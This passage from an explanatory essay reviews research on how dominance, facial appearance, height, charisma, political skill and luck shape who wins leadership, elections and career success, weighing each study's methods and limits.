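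Weak punishment may matter more. According to Iowa State University's account of research on psychopathy, leaders responsible for scandals and harassment often keep getting promoted because their victims find another job instead of complaining. The organisation then loses the people who could have warned it.

Fear and insecurity also seem to help dominant leaders. According to *Rebels with a cause*, people are usually reluctant to grant influence to someone who intimidates them, but they become more willing when the economy is uncertain or their group is competing with another. Kakkar and Sivanathan (2017), in *When the appeal of a dominant leader is greater than a prestige leader*, tested the effect of economic uncertainty with data on more than 140,000 people in 69 countries. In a survey about the 2016 American presidential election, people in areas with more poverty, unemployment and empty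 housing were more likely to favour Donald Trump, the more dominant candidate. Across countries, support for a strong leader who need not bother with parliament or elections was higher when unemployment was higher. People who felt they had little control over their lives were especially drawn to such leaders.

This is good evidence that hard times change what people want, though a strong leader may also appeal to voters who think parliament has failed them. Wanting a dominant leader also differs from submitting to one. Tsimane villagers who fear a strong man submit to protect themselves from him, while voters who choose a dominant president usually expect him to be aggressive towards someone else. Those voters feel a kind of respect for his dominance, and a politician can gain from seeming ruthless to outsiders while being generous to supporters.

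Ruthless people might gain the most where no state prevents violence. Men who seize power in a coup sometimes kill their rivals, which managers cannot do. Napoleon Chagnon reported in 1988 that among the Yanomamö of Venezuela and Brazil, men who had taken part in a killing had more than twice as many wives and about three times as many children as other men. Critics replied that the killers were older on average and that Chagnon had left out those who had died.

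Beckerman and colleagues (2009) collected the life histories of 95 warriors, living and dead, among the Waorani of Ecuador, who once had one of the highest known rates of killing. The most aggressive men had no more wives than milder men and fewer children who survived. They suggest that revenge explains why the Waorani differed from the Yanomamö. The Yanomamö had long periods of peace between raids, in which a killer could raise a family, while the Waorani kept retaliating, often against the killer's wife and children as well.

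## How much do height and facial appearance affect who is chosen?

People judge strangers by their faces before the strangers have said or done anything. To test whether these judgments affect elections, psychologists show participants photographs of the winner and the runner-up in a race and ask which looks more competent. They discard the answer if the participant recognises either face. If looks had nothing to do with votes, the more competent-looking candidate would win about half the races.

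Todorov and colleagues asked participants which of two candidates for the US Congress looked more competent (*Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes*, 2005). Ballew and Todorov did the same for candidates for state governor, collecting the judgements for the 2006 races two weeks before the vote (*Predicting political elections from rapid and unreflective face judgments*, 2007). The table shows how often the winner was the candidate whom most participants thought more competent.

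| Races | Number | Share won by the more competent-looking candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, 2000 to 2004 | 95 | 71.6% |
| House of Representatives, 2002 and 2004 | 600 | 66.8% |
| Governors, earlier races | 89 | 64.0% |
| Governors, 2006 | 35 | 68.6% |
| Senate, 2006 | 29 | 72.4% |

Candidates who looked more competent also tended to win by larger margins. In the 95 Senate races, the correlation between judgements of competence and margin of victory was 0.44, so the judgements accounted for about 19% of the variation in margins. In the 89 governors' races, they accounted for only 7%.

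These hit rates come from pooling many participants' answers. In the experiment on governors, individual participants picked the winner only about 57% of the time. Pooling cancels out their individual tastes and leaves the slight preference they share.

People need very little time to form the impression. Judgments made after seeing each pair of faces for one second predicted the winners of 67.6% of the Senate races. Ballew and Todorov cut the time to a tenth of a second and found no significant difference between that and unlimited time, although the tenth-of-a-second group got only 59.6% of the races right, which on its own could be luck. Participants told to think carefully agreed with the voters slightly less often than those who answered quickly, a difference of only three or four races out of 55.

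Children can often pick the winner of an election from the candidates' faces. In *Predicting Elections*, Antonakis and Dalgas (2009) had 681 Swiss children aged 5 to 13 play a computer game based on Odysseus's voyage. Each child then saw the faces of two rival candidates from French parliamentary elections held six years earlier and chose one as captain for another trip. The children picked the winner 64% of the time (the best-known figure, 71%, comes from a statistical model), compared with 60% for a separate group of university students who rated the same faces for competence. Voters' first impressions therefore probably owe little to their experience of politics.

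Studies disagree about which impression matters. When Todorov and colleagues asked about seven traits, looking competent, intelligent and like a leader predicted Senate results, while looking honest or likeable did not. Attractiveness made no difference after they controlled for apparent competence. But Sebastian Jäckle and colleagues found that attractiveness, rather than apparent competence, predicted votes in House races, according to PsyPost (2020).

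### Do faces win votes?

Better-looking candidates could win more often even if no voter cared about looks. A party with a good chance of winning may find it easier to recruit impressive candidates, and a rich campaign can pay for a better photographer.

Differences in photography are the easier explanation to rule out. Antonakis and Dalgas used official portraits from the French parliament's website, and only races in which the sitting member had lost. The losers had won an election before and had the advantages of office, yet they tended to look less competent than the people who beat them. *Looking the Part* (Lenz and Lawson, 2011) lists other studies in which the link between appearance and winning held, including one from Finland that compared candidates of the same party.

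Recruitment explains part of the link between candidates' faces and election results. Atkinson, Enos and Hill (2009), in *Candidate Faces and Election Outcomes*, rated the faces of 972 congressional candidates and found that the party out of office ran candidates with higher-rated faces in closer races. After allowing for this, they estimated that a Senate challenger's face was worth about 4 percentage points among independent voters and 1 to 3 among partisans. The challenger's face did not decide any of the 99 Senate elections they studied. They published a correction in 2010, so these figures are best read as approximate.

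In *The Right Look*, Berggren, Jordahl and Poutvaara (2010) estimate a larger effect of facial appearance. They found that politicians on the right look better than those on the left in Australia, Finland, France and the United States, and estimated that this raised the Republican share of seats by an average of 6% in Senate elections between 2000 and 2006. That is hard to reconcile with the lower estimate, in which faces decided none of 99 elections. The lower estimate seems safer because it accounts for how close each race already was.

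The best evidence that candidates' looks affect how people vote comes from randomised experiments. For *Face Value?*, Ahler and colleagues gave voters ballots just before primary and general elections, some with candidates' photographs and some without. Voters who saw the photographs were more likely to choose the better-looking candidate. In general elections the photographs affected only voters who knew little about politics, but in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, they also affected well-informed and strongly partisan voters.

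Lenz and Lawson found a similar pattern in the 2006 elections for governor and senator. They combined Ballew and Todorov's face ratings with a survey that asked people how they would vote, how much television they watched and what they knew about politics. They reasoned that people who vote on looks must have seen the candidates and know little else about them. Among the least informed quarter of voters, a candidate who looked more competent to 70% of raters did better than one who looked more competent to 50%. In the governors' races, the difference was about 6 percentage points among those who watched a lot of television and 2 points among those who watched less. More informed voters showed no such pattern. The result held when Lenz and Lawson controlled for campaign spending, which could otherwise have explained it because candidates with more money buy more television advertising.

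Across all voters, the effect of looks is small. With party loyalty and political views held constant, the same advantage in looks was worth 2 to 4 points in Senate races and at most 1.4 points in governors' races. That can decide a close contest, but most are not close. The estimates also apply only to people already in contention, because the experiments compare the two leading candidates, who have usually already won a party's nomination.

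Looks matter far more when voters have almost no other information about the candidates. Banducci and colleagues (2008) studied elections to British neighbourhood boards, where the ballot had photographs but no party labels. Lenz and Lawson report that the best-looking candidates in these elections had close to a 90% chance of winning, and the least appealing about 10%. Ecuador also prints photographs on its ballots. In *The effects of candidate appearance on electoral success*, Carrion and Carroll found that attractiveness helped candidates in Ecuador's 2019 municipal elections most when they had a prominent place on the ballot.

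### Are competent-looking people more competent?

Voting on looks would be reasonable if faces revealed ability. Todorov and colleagues found no good evidence that people can read character traits from a face. They cite the captain of the *Beagle*, who nearly turned Charles Darwin away because he thought a man with such a nose would lack energy and determination. Later studies of whether faces reveal traits have had mixed results, and Lenz and Lawson noted in 2011 that nobody had tested whether politicians with appealing looks do the job better.

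Researchers have compared chief executives' looks with their companies' results, which are public. Graham, Harvey and Puri (2017), in *A Corporate Beauty Contest*, showed photographs to nearly 2,000 people, who thought that chief executives looked more competent than other people, and that those at large companies looked more competent than those at small ones. Competent-looking executives were also paid more, but the study found no sign that their companies performed better. Rule and Ambady (2008) found that chief executives with more powerful-looking faces ran more profitable companies. But they measured total profit, which is larger at larger companies, so perhaps large companies just hire powerful-looking people.

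Voice seems to matter in the same way. Mayew, Parsons and Venkatachalam (2013) measured the voices of 792 male chief executives. On average, those with voices 22 hertz deeper, the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles, ran companies about $440 million larger and earned $187,000 more a year. Klofstad and Anderson (2018) found that people prefer politicians with deeper voices, but that these politicians are no better at leading.

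### Personality scores from photographs

Some economists now think software can find information in faces that people miss. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) collected the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 people who had graduated from American business schools since 2000, and used an algorithm to estimate each person's Big Five traits from the photograph. The algorithm's developers had trained it on photographs of volunteers who had also filled in a personality questionnaire, and its estimates correlated with the volunteers' answers at between 0.14 and 0.36.

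Guenzel and colleagues then ranked the graduates by the pay their estimated traits predicted. In their first job after business school, men in the top fifth earned 8.4% more than men in the bottom fifth, and for women the gap was 11.8%. After adjustment for school, race, age, attractiveness and photograph quality, the gaps were 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. The adjusted gap for the average man is roughly $6,700 a year, which is more than the premium for attractiveness in the same data, but nearly all of the variation in pay remained unexplained. The trait scores were only weakly related to grades or test results. A 2026 version of the paper adds that people tend to enter occupations that suit their estimated traits, and earn more when they do.

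A data company estimated the pay figures from things like job title, employer and location. The study therefore shows that the scores predict what kind of job a graduate gets, but it cannot detect pay differences between people with the same job at the same firm.

In *The reanimation of pseudoscience and its ethical repercussions*, Birhane and Andrews (2024) criticize the use of machine learning to read character from faces as a revival of physiognomy, the old belief that facial features reveal character. Gizmodo called the business school study "AI phrenology". Critics also commonly argue, as McGill University explains, that an algorithm that looks for many traits in small sets of photographs will find some of them by chance. This objection is weak against the business school study, which covered nearly 97,000 people.

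A better objection is that a photograph shows more than a face. Grooming, clothes and the choice of picture reflect a person's background and habits. Guenzel and colleagues controlled for smiles, glasses, blur and signs of editing, and got similar scores from student directory photographs taken about eight years earlier, but this can't rule out every such influence. The graduates also took no personality test, so nobody knows how well the scores describe them. And since employers see the same faces, the results could reflect a preference for people who look outgoing, whether or not they are, rather than a real effect of personality.

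### Height

Height is easier to measure than how competent a face looks, and its link with success is better established. Judge and Cable (2004), in *The Effect of Physical Height on Workplace Success and Income*, pooled earlier research and found a correlation of 0.24 between height and emerging as a leader, about as strong as the one for intelligence. By the rule from the first section, men at the one-in-a-thousand level of leadership would on average be about 5 cm taller than other men. In four other samples totaling about 8,600 people, each extra inch of height was associated with $789 more pay a year, after controlling for sex, age and weight. At that rate, someone six feet tall would earn about $166,000 more over a 30-year career than someone seven inches shorter.

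Much of this premium reflects traits that accompany height rather than height itself. Children who are well fed and healthy grow taller and also do better on intelligence tests. Case and Paxson (2008), in *Stature and Status*, found that taller children already scored higher at age three, before school could have made a difference, and that childhood test scores accounted for a large part of the adult premium. Persico, Postlewaite and Silverman (2004) emphasised adolescence. They found that among white men in Britain and the United States, height at 16 predicted adult wages, and height gained later added almost nothing. This is evidence against plain prejudice, because employers who simply liked tall men would pay for adult height, whenever it was gained. They suggest instead that tall teenagers join more teams and clubs and learn social skills there.

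Lundborg, Nystedt and Rooth (2014) studied 450,000 Swedish conscripts, including many brothers. After they controlled for cognitive and non-cognitive ability, family background and muscular strength, a substantial height premium in earnings remained, mainly because very short men earned little. Discrimination against very short men could explain this, but it would do little to explain who reaches the top. In the Swedish data on chief executives, height mattered less than either cognitive or non-cognitive ability.

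Height itself may raise income, but family background could explain some or all of the genetic evidence for this. Tyrrell and colleagues (2016) used genes that affect height to test the idea in about 120,000 Britons, and found that people with genes for being taller had higher household incomes. But tall children tend to have tall parents, who may be richer. When Brumpton and colleagues (2020) compared siblings, whose genes differ by chance, most of the apparent effect of height on education disappeared. They did not test income this way, so height may still affect pay through how others treat tall people.

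Taller candidates in American presidential elections have received more of the popular vote, but they have not been significantly more likely to win. Stulp and colleagues (2013) found this in *Tall claims?*, which covered every election because earlier writers had tended to choose those that fitted the popular claim that the taller candidate wins. The difference in height accounted for about 15% of the variation in the popular vote. Presidents were also much taller than other men born at the same time, so whatever favours tall men, whether their height, their health or their upbringing, may have most of its effect before the final contest.

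## Can charisma and political skill be learned, and do they bring power?

People can do little about their height or the shape of their face, but they can change how they speak and whom they get to know. Whether that could make them charismatic depends on what charisma is. The German sociologist Max Weber, who borrowed the word from writing on religion, used it for a rare gift of body and spirit. In his account, people obey charismatic leaders because they believe these leaders have exceptional, even superhuman, powers. Such leaders tend to appear in times of distress, promise to rescue their followers, and break with tradition and rules. Their authority fades with time, and bureaucracy takes over again.

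Weber never specified what charisma consisted of, and later definitions were often circular. Robert House, who introduced charisma to psychologists in 1977, described charismatic leaders as people whose abilities have "profound and extraordinary effects on followers", which makes it true by definition that charisma works. *Charisma* (Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues, 2016) defines it by what the leader does, as "values-based, symbolic, and emotion-laden leader signaling". A charismatic leader appeals to a sense of right and wrong, uses images and stories to make the message vivid, and shows emotion. By this definition, a person can be charismatic without having any influence, perhaps because the audience has different values. Researchers can therefore measure the signals first and then test whether they influence people.

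The definition leaves out much of what Weber meant by charisma. It counts a sales manager who tells good stories as charismatic, even though his staff would probably not take great risks for him. Findings about this everyday kind of charisma may not apply to prophets and revolutionaries.

### Twelve tactics

*Can Charisma Be Taught?* (Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti, 2011) lists twelve tactics that charismatic leaders use. Nine are verbal: metaphors, stories, contrasts, lists, rhetorical questions, moral conviction, putting the group's feelings into words, setting high goals, and expressing confidence that the group can reach them. The other three are an animated voice, facial expressions and gestures. Metaphors and stories make a message easier to understand and remember, a list sounds complete, and a rhetorical question makes people wait for the answer.

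Suppose the head of a hospital department has to announce, "We will open on Saturdays to reduce waiting times." Using several of the tactics, the head could instead say: "Last month a man found a lump on a Friday and lay awake until Tuesday. Is that what we trained for? We came here to treat patients, not to guard a queue. Making him wait was wrong. By June nobody will wait more than a day, and I know this team can do it." This version has a story, a rhetorical question, a contrast, a metaphor, a moral judgement, a high goal and an expression of confidence. However, it leaves out the Saturday opening, which the staff would probably want to know about.

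Good wording may not help much if the speaker reads it in a flat voice. *Judging a Book by Its Cover* describes two laboratory experiments that varied the content and delivery of a presentation separately. Delivery had more influence than content on how charismatic the speaker seemed, and its effect was immediate.

### Does training work?

Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti tested whether people can learn the tactics. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 34 middle managers at a large Swiss company, all volunteers, to be trained either immediately or after the study. The training began with a five-hour workshop, in which managers watched scenes from *Dead Poets Society* and other films and practised short speeches. Each manager then wrote a plan for becoming more charismatic and discussed it with the trainer for about an hour.

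About ten colleagues rated each manager's charisma before the training and again three months after it. On a scale from 0 to 4, the trained managers went from 2.46 to 2.99 and the others from 2.49 to 2.88. Both groups may have risen so much just because the second questionnaire used a different scale. The trained managers gained 0.14 points more than the others, or roughly 0.4 SDs, which is enough to move an average manager ahead of about two thirds of the group.

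With so few managers, the difference between the two groups' final ratings could easily have been chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for each manager's earlier rating. They had planned this adjustment, and it is reasonable because earlier and later ratings correlated at 0.87. A bigger worry is that the managers nominated the colleagues who rated them. The researchers asked for many names to limit favouritism and told the trained managers to keep the training secret.

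In the second experiment, 41 business students gave a speech on video, learned the tactics, and gave the speech again six weeks later. Outside raters rated speakers who used more of the tactics as more trustworthy, competent and influential, according to the British Psychological Society. The society also warns that beginners who overdo the tactics can parody themselves. The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, although the researchers tried to remove this effect by adjusting for general communication skills. Across the two experiments, training raised ratings of charisma by an average of 0.62 SDs.

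A 2026 replication by Klüser and colleagues had mixed results, according to FORRT's entry on *Can Charisma Be Taught?*. Training again made leaders use more of the tactics, and followers generally thought better of leaders who used them, but not on every measure.

So training probably does make people seem somewhat more charismatic, which gives audiences a reason to be careful about inferring ability from charisma. *Charisma* leaves open whether more able leaders learn these skills more easily. If they do, a charismatic speech would be some evidence of ability. But that evidence can't be very strong if a few hours of training can noticeably improve how a manager comes across.

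### Speeches and output

Being rated charismatic does little for a leader unless it changes what people do. Antonakis, D'Adda and colleagues (2021), in *Just Words?*, hired temporary workers to prepare envelopes for a hospital's fundraising campaign. Some heard a standard speech, some heard a speech with more charismatic elements, and others had a financial incentive to produce more. In the 2019 version of the paper, the charismatic speech raised output by about 17% over the standard one, roughly as much as performance pay did. A leader who can raise output that much with a speech has an advantage over one who has to pay workers more to get the same increase.

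But the effect seems to depend on the setting. The same researchers ran laboratory games in which everyone gains if all players contribute money, but each player is tempted to keep their own. Speeches with more charismatic elements raised contributions by up to 19%, but in some social contexts they raised them much less. *Effects of charismatic leadership and rewards on individual performance* describes an attempt to repeat the envelope experiment with 118 participants and speeches on video. Extra pay raised output again, but the charismatic speech did not. The researchers suspected that the sample was too small, or that the workers had too little in common with the people the charity helped. The second explanation would fit the idea that charisma only works on people who share the speaker's values.

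### Does charisma win power?

Some evidence that charisma brings power comes from American presidential elections. In an early analysis, Philippe Jacquart and Antonakis counted the nine verbal tactics in candidates' nomination acceptance speeches from 1916 to 2008. The counts helped predict who won, even after allowing for the state of the economy.

Jacquart and Antonakis, in *When does charisma matter for top-level leaders?* (2015), explain why charisma should matter more when a leader's results are unclear. Voters credit or blame a leader for clear results, but otherwise they have to judge by whether the candidate seems like a leader. The election data fitted this pattern, and so did an experiment in which people judged whether a company should keep its chief executive. According to LSE's *When do charismatic leaders rise to the top job*, the chief executive's charisma also helped when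 the company's results were clear, but less.

The theory is plausible, but there were only 24 presidential elections between 1916 and 2008, which is very few for separating the effects of charisma, the economy and the combination of the two. Jacquart and Antonakis correctly forecast Barack Obama's re-election seven weeks before the 2012 vote, but one correct forecast in a race between two main candidates is weak evidence for the theory. A candidate with a stronger campaign may also have better speechwriters.

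If charisma wins votes, Adolf Hitler's campaigns should show it. He gave 455 public speeches between March 1927 and March 1933, to a total audience of at least 4.5 million, while the Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to over 37% in July 1932. In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) tested whether the speeches caused the rise. Hitler tended to speak in big towns, where the party was gaining less, so they estimated each county's chance of a visit from factors such as its population, earlier Nazi vote and distance from an airfield. They then paired counties near a speech with similar counties further away, and compared how the Nazi vote changed from one election to the next.

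In the parliamentary elections, Hitler's speeches made almost no difference to the Nazi vote. Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero, and larger rallies or repeated visits did no better. In 1930, the speeches seem to have lowered turnout by 2.4 percentage points, judging by the change in similar areas Hitler did not visit. The communists seem to have lost the most from this, perhaps because Nazi paramilitaries frightened their voters.

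The exception was the second round of the 1932 presidential election. President Paul von Hindenburg limited the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances. The appearances gained Hitler one or two percentage points where he spoke, according to IFLScience. He had trailed Hindenburg by 19 points in the first round, and he lost the second.

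Selb and Munzert go a little too far when they conclude that their results cast doubt on the importance of charismatic leaders to populist movements. Their method can only detect effects that were stronger near a speech than elsewhere. If Hitler's reputation as a speaker attracted activists and donors across Germany, the party would have benefited in counties he didn't visit too. Selb and Munzert reply that news of the speeches did not travel far, since most of the media were hostile and the party's own newspaper had few readers. This makes a large effect on distant voters unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against an effect on party members. Hitler also became head of government by appointment, so his hold over his party may have mattered as much as his effect on a crowd.

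Other Nazi campaigning may have worked better. *Going Viral* (2025) found that Nazi marches through Hamburg raised average support for the party, though people in some areas turned against it after seeing them. But the marches are better evidence of the power of crowds than of a leader's charisma.

Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the charismatic founder of modern Turkey, visited more than a quarter of Turkish cities between 1923 and 1938. In *Charismatic Leaders and Nation-Building*, Assouad (2021) measured his influence by how many parents gave their children names in "Pure Turkish", the new language the state was promoting. To avoid comparing places Atatürk had chosen for political reasons, Assouad also used districts he visited only because they lay along his route. The visits raised the use of such names by 7%. The effect grew for up to fifteen years before it disappeared, according to the Toulouse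 School of Economics (2022).

A 2020 version of Assouad's paper found that Atatürk's visits had more effect than those of his prime minister, İsmet İnönü. This suggests that something about Atatürk himself mattered, not just a visit from a powerful politician, though a president's visit may also have more influence than a prime minister's. Atatürk's effect came mostly from cities where he met local elites rather than crowds, and his visits also led to new local branches of his party.

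The German and Turkish results probably differ mainly because Atatürk already ruled. The state backed his visits, and local notables had good reasons to please him. Hitler was competing with other parties for voters who heard from all sides, and many people at his rallies presumably supported him already. He did best in the one short campaign in which his opponent stayed at home. The two studies also measured different things. Parents can choose a fashionable name without changing their political loyalties. Assouad could also follow names for years, while Selb and Munzert looked for an effect at the next election.

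The American results are easier to reconcile with the German ones because Jacquart and Antonakis compared rival candidates whom the whole country could hear or read about. Their method would pick up a nationwide effect that a comparison of counties would miss. A small effect can also decide a close race. These results don't suggest that charisma alone can bring an unpopular cause to power. Selb and Munzert put more weight on mass unemployment and weak support for democracy in explaining Hitler's rise, which fits Weber's view that charismatic leaders emerge from crises.

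### Political skill

Charisma is mostly about addressing followers, but a career also depends on private dealings with bosses, rivals and allies. These take political skill, which psychologists divide into four parts: reading people accurately, influencing them, building networks, and seeming sincere.

Munyon, Summers and colleagues (2015), in *Political Skill and Work Outcomes*, pooled the research and found that politically skilled people have more successful careers and better reputations. Political skill also predicted job performance after controlling for the Big Five and cognitive ability, so it isn't just intelligence or extraversion. It seems to matter about as much as intelligence for pay. In a meta-analysis by Ng and colleagues, quoted in the forum post *Political Skills which Increase Income*, salary correlated at 0.29 with political knowledge and skills and at 0.27 with cognitive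 ability.

Networking seems to be the most useful part of political skill. *Career success implications of political skill* (2009), a study of 191 employees, found that networking accounted for most of the link between political skill and outcomes such as pay and promotions. Munyon and colleagues found that reading people was the only one of the four parts that did not predict job performance. Perhaps understanding a colleague's motives is of little use to people who can't act on what they understand.

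These are correlations, and promotion itself brings contacts. The studies also did not train anyone, so there is less evidence that people can learn political skill than that they can learn to speak charismatically. They can probably learn some of it, because building a network takes time and effort as well as talent. Researchers have studied political skill in workplaces rather than in politics. Blickle, Frieder and Ferris (2018) expected it to help politicians too, but noted that nobody had yet tested this.

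### Quick wits

Charisma may depend on mental speed, which intelligence tests only partly capture. William von Hippel and colleagues asked 417 people to answer 30 very easy questions, such as naming a precious gem, as fast as they could. Fast participants could name a gem in about 400 milliseconds, while slow ones took more than 900. They also took intelligence and personality tests, and their friends rated how charismatic, funny and quick-witted they were. Friends rated faster people as more charismatic, even after the researchers controlled for intelligence and personality, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Quick Thinkers Are Charismatic*.

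The researchers suggest that a quick thinker can consider several replies before a pause becomes awkward, and can hide a tactless first reaction. But speed did not predict other social skills, such as handling conflict or interpreting people's feelings. Part of the main result also comes from how charisma was scored, because one of the three ratings was "quick-witted", and friends would naturally call a fast talker quick-witted. Speed probably matters less for a prepared speech than for a debate or a dinner party.

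In an interview, *Fast Thinkers Are More Charismatic*, von Hippel said that IQ did not predict charisma once the researchers controlled for mental speed. Intelligence may still matter, because mental speed is, as he also pointed out, one of the most reliable predictors of IQ. If intelligent people are more charismatic because they think faster, controlling for speed removes that effect.

Charisma therefore seems to depend partly on quick thinking, and is non-cognitive only in the sense that IQ tests don't measure it. Leading a group well also seems to take thought. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) repeatedly assigned leaders to new groups at random to separate a leader's effect from the quality of the group. The leaders whose groups did best asked more questions, took more turns in conversation, and scored higher on social intelligence and on fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about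 unfamiliar problems. But a leader can give a charismatic speech without doing the thinking behind it, since presidents and chief executives can pay speechwriters to write their metaphors.

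## How much of success is luck?

Even a clever, charismatic and well-connected manager needs the top job to open up at the right moment. Sweden had far more managers with the right traits than large companies for them to run, so luck could have mattered a lot in who got those jobs. Luck here means anything that affects a person's success but doesn't depend on their abilities or choices. It can make the difference between rivals of nearly equal skill. The effects of early luck can also grow, because success often brings more success.

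### Many rivals, one winner

In his book *Success and Luck*, the economist Robert Frank uses a simulated contest to illustrate how luck can decide between close rivals. Skill counts for 98% of a contestant's score and luck for 2%. According to InvestmentNews' *Here's how much luck really plays a part in your wealth*, the most skilled contestant won only 22% of the time in a field of 1,000, and 6% of the time in a field of 100,000.

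To see how so little luck can matter so much, suppose that skill and luck scores both run evenly from 0 to 100:

performance = 0.98 × skill + 0.02 × luck

The most skilled of 100,000 people has a skill score of almost 100, so with average luck their total score is 99. About 250 rivals will score higher. One of them might have a skill score of 99.5 and a luck score of 90, for a total of 99.3. On these assumptions, the most skilled person wins about 3% of the time, and the winner typically has a luck score of about 99.

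However, the result depends heavily on the ceiling on skill, which crowds thousands of contestants together just below the maximum. If skill and luck follow bell curves instead, with the same weights, the best contestant is usually well ahead of the second best and wins about 95% of the time. If luck's share of the variation in performance rises to 5%, the most skilled of 100,000 contestants wins about half the time.

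The bell curve probably describes ability better, but the ceiling may suit contests in which judges can hardly tell the best apart. A Cato Institute review of Frank's book gives the example of the 2013 Van Cliburn piano competition, where 30 superb pianists competed for three prizes that transformed the winners' careers. If the jurors had felt slightly differently, other pianists might have won.

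Luck matters less when there are many places to fill. A simulation in the magazine Significance had 100,000 doctoral students compete for 450 professorships, with merit following a bell curve and luck given a weight of 5%. Nearly all the new professors were very good. Their average merit score was 92, against 75 for all students, and their average luck score was 69, against 50.

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu argued in 2012 that the most successful people may even be less able than those just below them. *A normative theory of luck* explains that exceptional success tends to occur in exceptional circumstances, where early luck can overwhelm merit. Suppose half of all people work in a steady field, where luck varies half as much as skill, and the other half in a volatile one, where luck varies three times as much as skill. Each person's result is their skill plus their luck, measured in points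 equal to one standard deviation of skill. People whose results are 2 points above average are, on average, 0.78 points above average in skill. For people whose results are 4 points above average, the figure falls to 0.43, because almost all of them work in the volatile field.

This could help explain why Sweden's top 1% of earners scored slightly lower on intelligence tests than the men just below them. But it doesn't happen everywhere. *Decision making and problem solving in organizations* reports that Liu and Tsay compared how often academic papers were cited with how academics judged the papers' impact, and found the biggest mismatch among moderately successful papers. The most cited papers needed both high quality and early recognition.

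### How success builds on itself

Sociologists call the second mechanism cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. The simplest model of it is an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. A player repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour.

If the first ball is black, the urn then holds two black balls and one red, so the chance of drawing black again is 2/3. The chance of two blacks in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two reds is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. For any number of draws, every possible count of blacks is equally likely. After 100 draws, black is as likely to have come up 3 times as 50 times, whereas a fair coin tossed 100 times nearly always lands heads between 40 and 60 times.

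Two colours that start equal in the urn usually end up unequal, and in the long run there is a 20% chance that one of them makes up more than 90% of the balls. The earliest draws matter most. The first draw changes the chance of drawing black next by 17 percentage points, while the hundredth changes it by less than one.

Talent can produce exactly the same record. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2025) compares the urn with a model in which each person's chance of success is picked at random between 0 and 1 and stays the same for life, regardless of earlier successes. Any given sequence of successes and failures is equally likely under both models, so no statistical test can tell them apart. The paper also proves that any set of career records fits both some model of pure reinforcement and some model of pure talent.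 The records of repeat founders, for example, are therefore not enough to tell whether ability or the first success explains their advantage.

Researchers can get around this in two ways. They can measure people's traits directly, as the Swedish army did, which gives a minimum estimate of how much lasting differences matter. They can also find cases where people got their first success by chance, and follow what happened next.

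### Giving success away at random

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts compared how popular the same songs became in separate groups of listeners. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, who could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the song and band names, and their downloads served as a measure of each song's quality. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

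Download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. They also made success harder to predict, because different songs took off in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of arranging them randomly in a grid. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and Watts (2009) got similar results with quite different participants.

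A false belief that something is popular can make it popular. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts secretly reversed the popularity ranking of songs in an artificial music market with 12,207 participants. Most songs then did well or badly in line with their false ranking, but the very best songs tended to recover in the long run.

Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues (2014) tried something similar with real people's projects. They chose 200 new projects on the fundraising website Kickstarter that had no donations yet, and donated to 100 of them at random. *Unique online experiments find success really does breed success* reports that 70% of the projects they helped attracted further donations, compared with 39% of the others. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes their other experiments on Wikipedia, a product review site and a petition site.

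But *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) reports that doubling the donation did not double the later funding. This suggests that a lucky start cannot sustain a weak project indefinitely, but it is not strong evidence for skill, because the urn also shows diminishing returns. Starting with one extra black ball raises the expected share of black from 50% to 67%, and a second extra ball raises it only to 75%.

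The effect also seems to be weaker in politics. In the 2014 experiment, extra signatures had no significant effect on how fast petitions gained more. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues tried again with 400 nearly identical petitions, and reported in *Success breeds success in collective political behavior* that extra signatures did attract more, but not many. People may care more about a petition's cause than about how many others have signed it.

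### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Careers are harder to experiment on, but a funding cut-off can substitute for random assignment. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared young scientists whose grant applications scored just above and just below the main Dutch research council's cut-off. The two groups were almost equally good, so any large difference in their later careers probably comes from the grant.

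| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners gained about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers. That was 40% of the gap between the best and worst applicants. Yet the winners' publications and citations were no better than expected from their original scores. The earlier grant itself may have impressed reviewers, or the money may have given the winners time to write better proposals.

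The losers were also less likely than the winners to apply for later grants, which accounts for roughly a third to a half of the gap in mid-career grants. When they did apply, about a quarter of their applications succeeded, compared with 44% of the winners'.

The Dutch effect may be unusually large. Vincent Traag and colleagues studied more than 100,000 applications to 14 grant programmes in four countries. They found that early winners did better later mainly because they applied more often, according to RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*. But among applicants close to the funding cutoff, 20% of the winners and 18% of the losers later got another grant, a difference that could be due to chance.

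Elections provide more direct evidence about political power. When a candidate wins by a few hundred votes, the weather or a late news story could have changed the result. The economist David Lee (2008) compared narrow winners and losers of US House seats. Barely winning raised a party's share of the next vote by about 8 percentage points and the candidate's own chance of winning the next election by roughly 40 points. As with the Dutch scientists, this is partly because many narrow losers do not try again.

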